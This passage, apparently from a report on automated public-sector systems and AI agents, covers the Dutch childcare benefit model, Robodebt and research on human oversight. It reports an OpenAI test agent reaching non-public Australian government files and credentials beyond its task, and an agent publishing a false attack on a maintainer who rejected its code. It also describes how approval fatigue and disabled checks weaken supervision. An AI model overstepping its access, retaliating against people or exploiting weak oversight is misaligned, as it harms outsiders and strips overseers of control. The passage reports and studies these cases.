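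*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), contains the clearest description of the model. The department introduced the model in 2013 and trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared new applications with these examples using several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and scored each application from 0 to 1. Every month, staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications. A high score could delay a payment and lead to a request for documents, but an official then decided what to do.

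One indicator raised the score of applicants who did not have Dutch nationality. The data protection authority found this in records from March 2016 to October 2018, while the tax authority said that it had used the indicator since 2013. Nationality alone could not produce a high score. It also had some legal relevance, because foreign residents can claim the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it also raised the scores of foreign applicants whose right to the benefit was beyond doubt. The data protection authority concluded that a less intrusive method was possible and that the practice was discriminatory. The tax authority removed the indicator when it no longer helped to predict errors. Its earlier predictive value would not have justified its use, because a statistical pattern among foreign applicants does not show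 whether a particular mother has filled in her form correctly.

Officials also used nationality in ways unrelated to the model. In July 2013, an official requested monthly lists of all applicants' nationalities to spot unusual increases within a group. When officials suspected organised fraud, they ran further searches that included nationality, and in two investigations they obtained the details of every applicant with a particular nationality. The data protection authority found these searches discriminatory too.

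The data protection authority checked the model's scorecards and found that the model did not use dual nationality, although some accounts say it did, including an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A Dutch citizen who also held a Moroccan passport counted only as Dutch. However, the tax authority had unlawfully kept information about dual nationality, which was part of the reason for the €2.75 million fine reported in IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* describes the use of nationality in risk profiles as discrimination and racial profiling. The data protection authority's findings support the charge of discrimination, but the authority attributes part of it to searches that people designed and ran themselves.

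Most of the fraud accusations probably did not begin with the model. At 100 applications a month, staff would have received about 6,000 in five years, but DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) says that the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and told them to repay thousands of euros.

Law and policy mainly determined what happened after an accusation. The parliamentary inquiry summarised in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) blamed all three branches of government. Parliament passed laws that did not distinguish fraud from small mistakes and made parents responsible for the accuracy of complicated information. Agencies had to save money and used expected repayments to justify further searches for fraud. Administrative courts knew how devastating the results were but failed to protect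 people. Even a perfectly fair model would have exposed some parents with minor errors to this treatment.

The discrimination was nonetheless widespread. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to be selected for checks or enforcement, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). This figure covers all of the authority's supervision, so it does not separate the model's effect from that of officials.

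Staff who checked a selected application knew only that it had received a high risk score, and could not see which indicators had produced it. They could examine the documents, but could not tell that the applicant's nationality had contributed to the file's selection. A person can catch a wrong decision in a single file more easily than an unfair pattern in how files were selected.

### What carries over to AI agents

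MiDAS is the closest of these systems to an AI agent because it carried a case from the first suspicion of fraud to collecting the money. An agent with access to the same databases, letters and payment systems could complete the same sequence without anyone deciding that a particular person had committed fraud. It might treat an unanswered message as a refusal to cooperate, especially if its instructions don't cover people who don't reply.

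Robodebt applied one mistaken assumption to hundreds of thousands of people, whereas a caseworker with the same misunderstanding could have harmed only those whose files she handled. An error shared by all of an AI agent's runs can spread in the same way.

In Australia and Michigan, officials had evidence of serious problems long before they stopped using the systems. The earlier calculation of people harmed misses this delay because it assumes that the harm stops as soon as someone discovers it. Better monitoring would have helped little while the authorities were willing to ignore tribunal rulings and successful appeals. The calculation should use the time until someone turns the system off, which can be longest where the errors bring in money.

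An AI agent could have avoided Robodebt's basic mistake by looking up when a student's job ended and reading her payslips, but the fixed rules of older systems are easier to examine afterwards. Once the Australian government accepted that income averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts that depended on it. Because an agent's steps can vary between runs, an authority that kept poor records might never find out whom it had wronged. Lawyers would also find it harder to bring a single case for everyone affected if there were no common formula to challenge.

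Gilman, who studies fraud-detection algorithms in the United States, argues that due process, privacy and discrimination law developed to restrain human actors and cannot by themselves deal with the scope, scale and opacity of these systems. The 2023 ruling on Michigan's supervisors is consistent with this view. The $20 million settlement is evidence against it, because the claimants won it with an ordinary constitutional argument. But it took them more than eight years, and most of those accused got nothing from it.

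### Other rights and how agents can affect them

Benefit systems show only some of the rights at stake. The table lists the main ways an unattended agent could affect other rights.

| Right | How the harm occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | The agent reads, combines or discloses more than its task requires | It searches a tenant's social media while handling a repair request |
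| Work | It rejects applicants or cuts off someone's access to paid work | It closes a courier's account after a false fraud alert |
| Expression | It removes lawful posts or suspends the people who wrote them | It deletes a report on police violence as violent content |
| Reputation | It records or repeats a false statement about someone | It tells a landlord that an applicant has unpaid debts |
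| Good administration | An authority acts without hearing the person or giving reasons | It rejects a permit and cannot say which document was missing |
| Effective remedy | The person doesn't learn of the action, or can't prove what happened | It sends the refusal to an old address and the appeal deadline passes |

One action can affect several rights at once. DutchNews (2022) reported a €3.7 million fine against the Dutch finance ministry for a blacklist of potential tax fraudsters that broke privacy law in six ways. A person on such a list loses control of her data, and every official who consults it may think less of her. The parliamentary inquiry found that agencies had also shared unsubstantiated risk scores, which made the consequences worse. An agent that writes a suspicion into a shared database could have the same effect without taking any further action.

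Automated systems often affect the right to work by deactivating workers' accounts, as in the case that drivers brought against Uber in Amsterdam. A platform can end someone's income this way without formally dismissing them. Removing a post can affect other people's freedom of expression as well as the author's, because they may stop writing about a subject if they expect to lose their accounts.

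The right to good administration in the EU Charter includes the right to be heard before an unfavourable measure is taken, to see one's file and to be given reasons for a decision. The Charter's article applies to EU institutions, but national authorities have similar duties under general principles of EU law when they apply it. The Dutch model shows how software can undermine the duty to give reasons, since an official cannot explain a selection she does not understand.

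Without an effective remedy, the other rights are worth little in practice. In Australia, people who went to a tribunal could have their own debts overturned, but the government kept using the same method on others. Correcting cases one at a time may be adequate when an official makes an isolated mistake, but it is poorly suited to a system that makes the same mistake thousands of times, because most of the people affected will never appeal.

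### Telling severe effects from minor ones

Almost anything an agent does with personal data affects some right, so organisations need to decide which effects deserve most attention. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer a useful test. They apply to companies and are not legally binding, but the same test makes sense for public authorities.

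The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe human rights impact* defines severity by scale (how grave the effect is), scope (how many people it affects or could affect) and irremediability (how hard it would be to restore those people to their previous position).

| Effect | Scale | Scope | Irremediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent sends a payment reminder twice | Slight annoyance | 50,000 customers | Nothing needs restoring |
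| A benefits office reverses a suspension before payday | Brief worry | 29 households | Low |
| Robodebt | Lost income, distress and, in some cases, a link to a death | About 433,000 people | Low for money, total for deaths |
| An agent discloses a woman's new address to a violent former partner | Danger to life | One household | Very high |

Under the framework's definition, any one of these characteristics can make an effect severe. This is clearly right for the disclosed address, since an effect on one household can be as serious as any in the table. But applied literally, the definition would also make the duplicate reminder severe if it reached enough people. An assessment should therefore require some minimum gravity before it gives weight to the number of people affected.

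The test also gives probability less weight than a score that multiplies likelihood by severity does. Under the Guiding Principles, severity matters most, and likelihood mainly helps a company decide which risks to deal with first. A one-in-a-million chance of disclosing a refuge's address therefore stays on the company's list of risks.

An assessment's result can depend on who makes it. *Phase 3*, the Danish Institute for Human Rights' guide to assessing digital products and services, advises considering effects from the perspective of the people who experience them. A parent could lose her childcare place, and then her job, because of a two-week delay that looks minor in an office's statistics.

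A small organisation can't assume that its effects will be small. Shift's *Pillar 2* reproduces the commentary to Guiding Principle 14, which says that small and medium-sized companies may have simpler procedures, but that some can cause severe harm and need measures to match, whatever their size. This applies especially to AI agents, since a letting agency with four employees could use one to screen thousands of tenants.

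### Evidence of benefits

Automation can also protect rights by speeding up administration, since delays harm people who are entitled to help. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports on a later audit of how the state's unemployment agency handled claims during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. In December 2022, about 800,000 fraud investigations were still open, and the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. Some of these claims may have been fraudulent, but honest claimants were also waiting for money they needed. Software that cleared the simple cases quickly and correctly would have helped them. But the audit does not measure any such benefit, and the agency was already using automated rules from MiDAS to close investigations.

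Errors can also favour the claimant, at the public's expense. Charette describes an automated system that the US Department of Veterans Affairs used to rate disabilities, which awarded considerably higher benefits than human assessors would have approved. Staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings despite this large and consistent error, so a low override rate does not show that a system is accurate.

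The Dutch model also had a reasonable purpose. The department's director said it was meant to find mistakes while payments were still provisional, so that parents would not face large repayments at the end of the year. This could have helped families, since asking for a missing document in March is much kinder than demanding €5,000 the following January. The data protection authority's report records this as the model's aim but does not give the number of families who avoided a repayment.

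Software can also find people who have missed out on help. School districts in the United States match records to find children whose households receive food assistance, then enrol them in free school meals without an application from their parents. Robodebt also compared two databases, but used the results to issue debts. Mistakes in enrolling children for meals will usually be less harmful, since a child who wrongly receives lunch loses nothing. An authority that wants the benefits of unattended automation at lower risk could begin with actions like this and leave suspensions, penalties and accusations to people.

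Automated systems can fail to save the state as much money as promised. Robodebt recovered A$751 million in unlawful debts that the government then had to refund, and the two settlements together may cost it up to A$660.5 million more. In Michigan, much of the money that made MiDAS look successful in its first year also came from people who had done nothing wrong.

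## What AI agents have done to people outside the task

The earlier benefit systems harmed people whose own claims they were processing. An AI agent can also affect people unconnected to its task, because it chooses for itself which websites to visit, whom to contact and what to publish. In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, none of the people affected had asked for the agent's help. The known harm was small compared with that from Robodebt or MiDAS, but the cases give some idea of how long such actions can go unnoticed and who discovers them.

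### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website while looking for a statistic. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model was supposed to answer research questions from published data. According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the statistic was government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

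The agent had trouble finding the answer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where Services Australia publishes figures about the country's public health insurance. This happened at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States). The agent retrieved public and non-public material and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says it did not intend any of this.

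Nobody at OpenAI or Services Australia noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it only because a July attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led it to review earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Australia. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tips from the public. This was just under 83 days after the breach, or 84 counting from the American date.

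The email then went unread for almost 36 hours, until staff made their daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. Prime Minister Albanese's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived, and he announced it on 24 September, 97 days after the breach.

These delays had different causes. For the first 54 days, nobody had examined the records of the run closely enough to find the breach. For the next 29, OpenAI knew about the breach but had not told the agency, so the agency could not repair the portal. Reading the inbox faster would have saved only a day or two. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese criticised the late notice but said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

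### Whether the agent saw anyone's personal data

OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent saw any patient's records. Australian officials gave a separate reason to believe this, saying that the portal holds only totals and averages for groups and is separate from the systems that hold individual Medicare claims. Albanese said that the evidence available in September showed no wider compromise of the network.

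However, OpenAI changed its account of what the agent had obtained. In an email on 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials, which are the passwords and keys that open computer systems. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said publicly that the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. The correction shows that the email was too reassuring on a point that mattered to the agency's security, though not that patients were affected.

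Patients' right to privacy was at risk, but on the available evidence the agent did not violate it. Patients were protected because the portal was separate from the claims systems, regardless of what the agent would have done with their records. If Services Australia had kept both on one server, the same search for a statistic could have exposed medical histories, and patients would still not have known for three months.

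OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian organisations. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used a public mapping tool and received technical information such as system settings and logs. Agents retrieved survey totals from a Victorian health reporting system, and OpenAI says it is unclear whether the totals were meant to be accessible. Agents also downloaded material from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare that appears to have been public already. OpenAI reported no access to individual crime or medical records at any of the three.

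### The October hearing and the government's response

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, after chief executive Sam Altman declined to appear. Asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers, Kwon said staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He accepted that this was a mistake.

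Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. Services Australia has a cybersecurity centre that operates around the clock. A small charity or medical practice would have even less chance of noticing an agent that took some files and left.

Kwon said OpenAI would now notify organisations immediately, even with incomplete information. It had also begun to monitor models in real time during tests, with an alarm that sounds if they use the internet in an unauthorised way. As an early example of the result, he told the committee that in the week before the hearing OpenAI had notified the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours. This is much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case that the company itself reported, and the alarm did not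 prevent the incident.

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was that it "consider" mandatory reporting of such incidents. The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He called the incident completely unacceptable but said its direct implications were minor.

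The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Services Australia has received an apology, an offer of technical support and a warning about a weakness in its portal. No patient is known to have lost anything, so there has been nobody to compensate.

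### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh by name after he rejected its work. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free software library that scientists and engineers use to draw charts. Maintainers review proposed changes and decide which to accept. Shambaugh gives his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and later posts on his blog.

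The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer and connect it to online accounts. On 10 February, it proposed a small change meant to make Matplotlib faster. Shambaugh rejected the proposal because the project had reserved the task for human contributors so that newcomers could learn.

The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a post on its own blog with his name in the title. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice against AI and claimed he had acted out of insecurity, to protect his position. It cited his own speed improvements to Matplotlib as proof of hypocrisy. According to Shambaugh, it also presented invented details as facts. The agent linked to the post in the public discussion of its rejected proposal, so he learned of the attack within hours.

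The main right at stake was reputation, which European human rights law treats as part of private life when an attack is serious enough. Shambaugh could answer the accusations because he understood the technology and had readers of his own. He worried about people who could not, and about a job applicant whose prospective employer searched for her name with an AI system, which might find the accusation but not the explanation.

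The agent soon published an apology. The technology news site Ars Technica later withdrew an article about the case because it had attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented.

About a week after the attack, someone claiming to be the agent's operator came forward anonymously. This person described the agent as an experiment in whether AI could contribute to scientific software. By this account, the operator had told it to look for projects, propose changes and blog about its work, and had then left it mostly alone. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually told it to answer them itself. The person denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

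The operator had also shaped the agent's behaviour through a file describing its personality. The file contained instructions to have strong opinions, defend free speech and not back down when it believed it was right. These instructions do not mention Shambaugh, but they make a hostile response to rejection easier to understand.

Shambaugh found from the account's public activity that it had been active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared about eight hours in. He thought the agent had most likely written and published the post without specific direction. The activity pattern supports the claim that software was running the account, but it doesn't rule out a short private message from the operator telling the agent to respond. The only direct evidence about whether the operator sent such a message comes from an anonymous person with an obvious reason to deny it.

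On the available evidence, the operator chose the agent's purpose and temperament and let it publish freely, but probably did not choose its target. Even without foreseeing the attack, the operator could have prevented it by requiring approval before the agent posted anything about a named person. Because the operator was anonymous, Shambaugh also had no one he could easily hold responsible.

### Smaller intrusions and how the cases compare

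An agent can bother people without being hostile. On 25 December 2025, Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, received an unsolicited email from an AI agent thanking him for his work. The agent belonged to AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage lets several agents pursue goals in public view. Sage had asked them to perform random acts of kindness. Pike was furious and said so publicly.

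Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, traced the email to Rob Pike through the project's public records in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025). The agent had found Pike's address in records of his programming work. Agents in the same project had earlier sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, many of which contained false statements. Sage later instructed the agents not to send unsolicited email.

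One unwanted message is a very slight intrusion into private life. But the agent had followed its instructions, and neither it nor Sage had considered whether the recipient would want the message. An organisation that used the same approach for debt collection or job references could do much more damage.

| Incident | Detection delay | Reversibility | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Up to 54 days at OpenAI; 88 days until Services Australia confirmed the weakness | The agency can repair the portal and replace credentials, but can't undo the disclosure | Apology and offer of technical help |
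| Attack on Shambaugh, February 2026 | Hours for Shambaugh; unclear for the operator | Deletion would not reach copies or people who had read it | Apology published by the agent |
| Email to Pike, December 2025 | Pike knew when he read it | Nobody can unsend it | New instructions for the agents |
| New South Wales hack, autumn 2026 | No more than 48 hours | Not established | Prompt notice to the government |

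Shambaugh and Pike quickly discovered what had happened because the agents had addressed them directly or left a link where they would see it, but neither could switch the agent off. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could stop its agent and Services Australia could repair the portal, but for weeks neither knew that anything was wrong. A victim can therefore learn of a harm long before anyone with the power to correct it.

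### What incident reports cannot show

These four cases do not show how often agents harm outsiders. Companies have mostly decided for themselves whether, when and to whom to disclose incidents. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary notifications. Another company that found a similar breach could reasonably fear that it would lose customers if the breach became public, so an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety.

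Companies are also the first to describe what their agents did, often from records only they hold. The changed statement about credentials illustrates the problem. Services Australia could confirm that its portal had a weakness, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation. But the public cannot compare their findings with OpenAI's while the full review is unpublished.

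Sources differ even on the number of organisations involved. HeadTopics reports that the agent accessed three government websites, while OpenAI lists four Australian organisations. The fourth belongs in a count of breaches only if the count includes failed attempts and downloads of public material.

To calculate a rate, researchers would need the number of harmful runs and the total number of comparable runs. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by the October hearing. Dividing the number of organisations by the number of runs would not give this rate, because many runs may have affected the same organisation and some runs may never have had access to the outside internet. OpenAI was also still reviewing tests going back to November 2025, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian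 inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports, so the number of organisations could rise.

A rate measured in training also might not apply to agents in use. The Medicare agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, which could make its behaviour worse than what customers would see. But customers may give their agents access to mailboxes and payment systems that a model in training would not have. For agents like MJ Rathbun, which private individuals run on their own computers, nobody has a complete count of runs.

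A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had examined "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. This is useful evidence about one company and one kind of incident, but the search may have missed some breaches, and the result has no bearing on other harms, such as a false statement in an email to someone's landlord.

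Harms are more likely to enter the public record when somebody can see them. Shambaugh could read the article about himself, and Pike had the email in his inbox. If a letting agency's AI agent confuses a tenant with someone who owes rent and ranks her last, she will probably just hear that the flat has gone to somebody else, and she would have no incident to report.

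## How well people supervise automated systems

For more than forty years, researchers have doubted that a person watching an automated system would notice its mistakes and stop them. Recent evidence mostly supports them, although people do catch some errors. So when an unattended agent harms someone, a human supervisor would not necessarily have prevented it.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As machines take over more of the routine work, their operators get less practice and lose track of what the machine is doing. They still have to step in when something unusual happens, which is when they are least prepared. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same is now happening to people who supervise AI agents.

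In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, also argued that people usually can't do what oversight policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He said agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works. While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Walter (2023) proposed that organisations use human overseers only where they have proved effective at preventing harm. The final Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but this requirement is not evidence that people can supervise them well. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong.

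### Hits, misses and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well people can tell a signal from background noise. In oversight, the signal is a wrong or unfair output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes an overseer who gathers cues, such as an odd figure or a missing document, until she has enough evidence to intervene.

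When a person supervises an automated system, stopping a wrong action counts as a hit, letting one through counts as a miss, and stopping a correct action counts as a false alarm.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong. The reviewer stops 80% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones. She catches 8 errors and misses 2, but she also stops about 50 of the 990 right actions. Only about one in seven of the actions she stops is wrong. If the right actions are benefit payments, about 50 households wait for money they are owed while the office looks into their cases.

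Her sensitivity, written d′, measures how well she can tell wrong actions from right ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −1.64 for 5%, so this reviewer's sensitivity is about 2.5. Someone who stops right and wrong actions at the same rate has a sensitivity of zero, whatever that rate is. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses the same formula to score how well people distinguish pictures of hazardous scenes from pictures of safe ones.

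The reviewer also has a criterion, the amount of evidence she needs before she stops something. She can change it without getting better at spotting errors. The table shows three reviewers with the same sensitivity of 2.5.

| When the reviewer stops an action | Wrong actions caught, of 10 | Good actions halted, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Only when she is fairly sure | 5.6 | 10 |
| As in the example | 8 | 50 |
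| At the first slight doubt | 9.5 | 198 |

A manager who tells staff to be more careful may get the result in the last row, where the office catches one or two more errors but delays about 150 more correct payments. To catch more errors without extra false alarms, the office has to raise the reviewer's sensitivity, for example by giving her better information or more time.

Sensitivity depends heavily on what the reviewer can see. In the earlier example of two people with the same name, the wrongful suspension looked like a correct one on the supervisor's screen. Even the most attentive reviewer would have had a sensitivity of zero on that evidence. To do better, she would have had to open the payroll search herself.

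Accuracy figures can hide poor supervision because errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 actions are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all without reading them makes the right choice 99% of the time.

### How many actions a person can check

The invented benefits office runs 2,000 checks a night. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, one night's checks take about 167 hours to review, or a full working day for 21 people. A single reviewer on an eight-hour shift would have about 14 seconds per check, hardly enough time to open the file, let alone compare the payslips. She might later take the blame for errors she had no chance of finding.

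Companies that sell agents acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes human review of every command as a bottleneck once an agent works for hours or several agents work in parallel.

The office could have a person check only the actions that matter most. Suppose the agent proposes 100 suspensions a night, including the 29 wrongful ones from the earlier calculation. Reviewing all 100 takes a little over eight hours. With the same hit and false alarm rates as before, the reviewer stops about 23 wrongful suspensions and about 4 justified ones. Most of the suspensions she stops are now wrongful, because errors are much more common among the proposed suspensions than among all 2,000 checks.

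This is a large improvement, but about six wrongful suspensions a night still get through, or roughly 80 over the 14 nights. She never sees the letters that went to an old address. The calculation also assumes that she is as alert for the last case of the evening as for the first.

### Overseers and biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on whether professionals correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then served as the experiment's job and loan applicants.

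The researchers trained models to predict who would do well at the sums, as a stand-in for hiring, and who would repay, as a stand-in for lending. For each task, a "generic" model used gender and nationality, and a "fair" model left them out. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. Their pay depended partly on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with a model which kind it was, and warned those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

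Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic models as often as the fair ones. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With a fair model, the gender preference disappeared but the nationality preference remained. With a generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

The professionals often went against the model's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. The professionals ignored fair and discriminatory advice about equally often, so their scepticism did not protect the applicants whom the generic models disadvantaged.

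In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer's point of view, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and recommends monitoring outcomes continuously.

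The experiment used artificial tasks and paid participants only about €4 to €6 on average, so professionals might take more care over a real job or loan. But the participants had an easier job than someone monitoring an agent that acts unless stopped. They made only 12 choices, which left little time to get bored, and no applicant could succeed or fail without their decision.

Other experiments have found that people follow biased advice more closely. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes one at the University of Washington. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice from a simulated AI. Their choices came to reflect the AI's bias. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so participants may have had little reason to prefer their own judgement.

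Oversight has also worked in some cases. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare workers who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and operators who took control when their self-driving car was heading into danger. Both groups probably saw something the system had missed, such as a family's circumstances or a hazard on the road. The article also reports an experiment in which people failed to learn, over several rounds, to disregard poor recommendations, and an explanation of how the algorithm worked did not help them.

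### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks permission for every command may interrupt its user dozens of times a day. People interrupted this often stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue" and reports that users of the company's programming agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

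A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers were careless. If 99% of an AI agent's commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of all its commands. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers need to know how reviewers respond to dangerous commands.

Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among people who saw the command early in a session, but only about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

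The test results do not include how often the testers refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity. The fall from 17% to 5% could mean that tired testers no longer noticed the danger. Or they may have noticed something odd but become less willing to interrupt their work over it. A clearer warning might help in the first case, whereas in the second the testers would need more time or a better reason to stop.

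The testers were not working on their own projects, so the test may underestimate how careful people are when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. Willison (2026), the programmer who traced the AI Village email, accepts that this kind of fatigue is real but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting planted instructions. The tester study also needs independent replication, but the refusal rate was so low that tripling it would still leave most of the dangerous commands approved.

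According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An organisation's written procedures may therefore require human approval for commands even though its staff have turned the checks off.

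### Whether anyone watches in real time

Live oversight seems to be rare even among people well placed to do it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about the agents they used at work. Sixteen used agents several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

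The developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits and wrote standing instructions before a task, planned the task with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed the result. They talked most about reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent work, and most looked at its reasoning only when something prompted them to. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

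The researchers think this was partly because the developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. Stepping in also did little good. One developer found that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, so he had to stop it, rewrite his request and start again. The agents' explanations of their own work were also too unreliable to use for supervision.

Developers also had difficulty reviewing the agent's work afterwards. One spent a long time trying to change a font size because he had not written the code himself. After every correction, developers felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. To save time, many trusted the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But they reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every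 line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, and what people remember doing may differ from what they did. The agents of mid-2025 were also less capable than current ones. Despite these limits, the study describes habits that could be dangerous in other settings. A developer can usually restore an earlier version of the code when a review finds a mistake, but a benefits office that relied on the same kind of review would discover a missed payment only after the recipient's rent was due.

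In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than beginners. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. None of the common reasons concerned harm to others, which is unsurprising for programming work, so the figures provide little evidence of how well users would protect other people.

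Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex. In the sample of single tool calls, 87% of those for the simplest tasks appeared to involve a human in some way, compared with 67% for the most complex. According to Anthropic, this is because approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Pausing helps only if the agent recognises that it is unsure, and an agent that has confused two people with the same name may not.

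### Does supervising agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI agents not only tires supervisors but also wears away the attention, judgement and subject knowledge they need.

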